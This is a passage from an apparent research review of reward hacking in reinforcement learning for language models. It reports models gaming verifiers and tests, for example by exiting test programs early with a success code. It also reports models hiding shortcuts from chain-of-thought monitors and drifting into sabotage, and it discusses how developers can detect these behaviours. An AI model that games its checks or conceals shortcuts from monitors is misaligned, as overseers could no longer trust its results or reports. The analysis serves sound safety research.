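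Defenders of partial credit can reply that models hack binary verifiers too. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analysed how this happens. Let p be the share of answers that the verifier accepts and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a right answer, the share of right answers is

correct = p × (1 − q)

If p rises from 50% to 60% while q rises from 30% to 50%, the average reward improves but the share of right answers falls from 35% to 30%. In general, correctness falls whenever

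p × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of p)

Moya and colleagues also worked out when q grows. Write s_G, s_H and s_N for the directions in which the model's weights would have to move to make right answers, accepted errors and rejected answers more likely. The share of accepted errors grows when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q × |s_H − s_G|² > 0

The second term is never negative, and for given directions it increases with q, so the more common errors already are, the more this term increases them. The first term can be positive or negative. It is positive if the change that favours right answers over rejected ones favours accepted errors even more. For example, learning to end with a confident number might help a model that guesses more than it helps one that calculates.

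In a small simulation, correctness improved throughout when 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start. At 30% it improved and then declined, and at 50% it declined from the beginning. The researchers then trained a language model with half a billion parameters to replace a string of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with the right last two digits but a wrong beginning. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

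This result is extreme because the researchers put the trick in the prompt and demonstrated it in 30% of the worked examples used before reinforcement learning. Still, it shows that a binary reward does not by itself protect against such tricks.

Binary rewards and partial credit carry different risks. If a binary reward gives credit for a wrong answer, the check contains a mistake, which a developer can fix once they find it. Partial credit rewards some wrong answers even when the code works as intended. But a wrong answer that passes a binary check earns as much as a right one, so the reward gives the model no reason to stop producing it, whereas a half-right answer under a sensible partial reward still earns less than a right one.

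The risk of rewarding wrong answers also depends on the subject. According to Gupta and Joshi, rule-based checkers for mathematics almost never accept a wrong answer, with a precision of at least 0.99, but they often reject right ones. Software tests are more prone to accepting wrong code. An automated attacker allowed repeated attempts found a known-incorrect patch that passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Replacing partial credit with a binary reward should therefore remove most of this risk for mathematics with short answers, but not for programming.

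### Penalties for known tricks

Once developers know a trick, they can subtract points for it. Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, did this for multiple-choice medical questions. Their prompt asked for reasoning in one pair of tags and the answer in another. Models sometimes stated the answer at once inside the reasoning tags, with no reasoning, or wrote their reasoning before the tags. The new reward was

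R = B − 0.5 × A − 0.3 × S

B is 1 for a right answer in the right format, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format, and −1 for a wrong answer in the wrong format. The published rule does not specify a value for a right answer in the wrong format.

The term A penalises disclosing the answer early. A small language model compares the meaning of the reasoning with a list of phrases such as "the correct answer is". If the highest similarity exceeds a threshold, A equals that similarity. The term S is a fixed penalty for writing too many words before the reasoning tag.

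The researchers trained two models with about 3 billion parameters on 1,000 questions. The table gives the share of answers showing either behaviour, first on questions from the same collection and then on health questions from another test.

| Model | Same collection | Other test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, untrained | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5, trained without the penalties | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5, trained with the penalties | 0.05 | 0.20 |
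| Llama 3.2, untrained | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.2, trained without the penalties | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.2, trained with the penalties | 0.06 | 0.36 |

The penalties seem to have worked for Qwen. Its accuracy on the first test also rose from 34% to 40%, though with a very wide margin of error. For Llama, the penalties halved the rate on the first test but left it above the untrained model's. On the other test, Llama's rate rose slightly and its accuracy fell from 20% to 15%.

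The bigger problem is that Tarek and Beheshti counted hacks with the same detectors they used for the penalties, so a model that still jumped to the answer but avoided the listed phrases would have counted as improved. They also asked two language models to rate reward hacking in the penalised Llama model's responses, but the two sets of ratings had zero correlation, so they don't show whether the penalties reduced hacking.

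### Rewards that depend on the written reasoning

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and developers read it to check whether a model is taking shortcuts. A reward that depends on the content of this text can make it less informative. This is a separate problem from scoring the answer badly.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe an accident of this kind at Google, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected what a model wrote in its reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which are for a small training run that was not part of any released model. Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of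 hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The 61% refers to vocabulary, and the number of openly discussed shortcuts probably fell much less. Suppose there were 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, and the total rose by the same 26%. There would be 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. Mentioned shortcuts would have fallen by only about 10%, from 89 to 80, while unmentioned ones would have quadrupled.

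In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty changed what the model wrote, but weaker evidence that it caused the additional shortcuts, because a model can learn shortcuts from any reward that reinforces them.

Anthropic has had such accidents too. The essay *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises the company for them and argues that they can give a misleading picture of how a model behaves. Reinforcement learning doesn't inevitably make reasoning harder to monitor, though, and *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* reports that earlier studies disagreed on whether it does.

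A check for reasoning tags is different because it gives the same reward whatever the tags contain, so a model gains nothing from hiding a shortcut there. It may still favour shorter reasoning. DeepSeek's reward for using one language depends on the words of the reasoning, but not on whether they reveal a shortcut. Tarek and Beheshti's penalty for early disclosure is closer to Google's accident, because a model can avoid the penalty by rephrasing.

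### Whether hacking spreads

A model that learns to exploit one reward might also misbehave elsewhere. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning in real Anthropic programming environments that allowed such cheating. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways training had never rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and attempting to sabotage code.

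These hacks made failing tests look successful, for example by ending the test program early with the code for success, rather than collecting format bonuses or partial credit. A model that collects 0.1 for using tags takes points that the developer openly offers. Telling the model during training that the hacks were acceptable greatly reduced the spread, even though the model still cheated. This suggests that the spread depends on whether the model has learned to treat the behaviour as forbidden. If so, collecting a format bonus should be much less likely to spread than tampering with tests, but the experiment didn't include a format bonus.

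### What a developer can monitor

The easiest safeguard is to log each part of the reward separately. Suppose good formatting earns 0.2 and a right answer earns 0.8. If the share of well-formatted answers rises from 20% to 100% while the share of right answers falls from 30% to 20%, the average reward rises from 0.28 to 0.36. Separate logs would show that correctness had fallen by a third, but the total would not. For Verma's search agent, logging the answer score and the behaviour score separately could have shown what was raising the total.

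Logging each reward component separately can't reveal an error inside a component. The sufficiency score, for example, rose smoothly while the explanations got worse. Moya and colleagues prove that for a binary verifier, even a complete record of prompts, answers, rewards and weights can't establish whether any accepted answers are wrong. If some were wrong, the verifier would still return the same rewards and training would produce the same record. A developer who knows the subject can check the answers, but that adds information the verifier didn't supply.

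Behavioural statistics can sometimes provide a warning. Within the first third of training, the number of features cited in Arunkumar and colleagues' padding runs moved away from the number in all the other early runs. Explanation length stayed normal, so a developer who logged only length would have missed the change.

A held-out measure of the goal is stronger evidence if it is independent of the training reward. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting a trusted reward alongside the training reward, and measuring the verifier's errors on the model's own answers at both the start and the end of training. Measuring errors at both points matters because the model can move towards answers that were rare when the developer first tested the verifier.

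A hacked model can score highest even on a separate test. Arunkumar and colleagues tested their models on real access rules that they hadn't used in training. The padding model got the highest F1, 0.779, because citing nearly everything happened to raise the score on those rules. Its precision was only 0.702, tied for the lowest. A developer who looked only at F1 would have chosen the hacked model, so it helps to report the measure that a known trick would lower.

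Trusted labels can also correct training. Moya and colleagues used them to lower the probability of wrong answers known to have been accepted, while leaving the growth in total acceptance roughly unchanged. On the digit task, this raised correctness from 2.2% to 97.2% when they checked every accepted answer, and to 95.2% when they checked a quarter of them. Their labels were always right and the task had one obvious trick, so a real project would probably need more labels. In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, using a trusted verifier on every tenth step turned a permanent stall into a delay, but preventing a collapse required using one on every second step.

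Developers can look for hacks by reading samples, which requires no trusted program. High-scoring answers are the best ones to read, because successful hacks score high. If 5% of them are hacks, a random sample of 50 has a 92% chance of containing at least one. If only 1% are, the chance drops to about 40%, and a developer would need to read about 300 for a 95% chance. The reader must also recognise the hack, which is easy when it is a program that prints "0" and harder when it is a plausible list of eight causes.

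Language models can read many more samples, but they miss subtle hacks. Gupta and Joshi report that a detector for hacks by coding agents improved its score from 0.45 to 0.63, where 1 is perfect, when it compared ten attempts at once. For hacks that depend on the meaning of the code, however, the scores stayed between 0 and 0.4. The reader also has to check the solutions, because one that read only the model's reasoning would have missed more than a third of the shortcuts by the end of Google's run.
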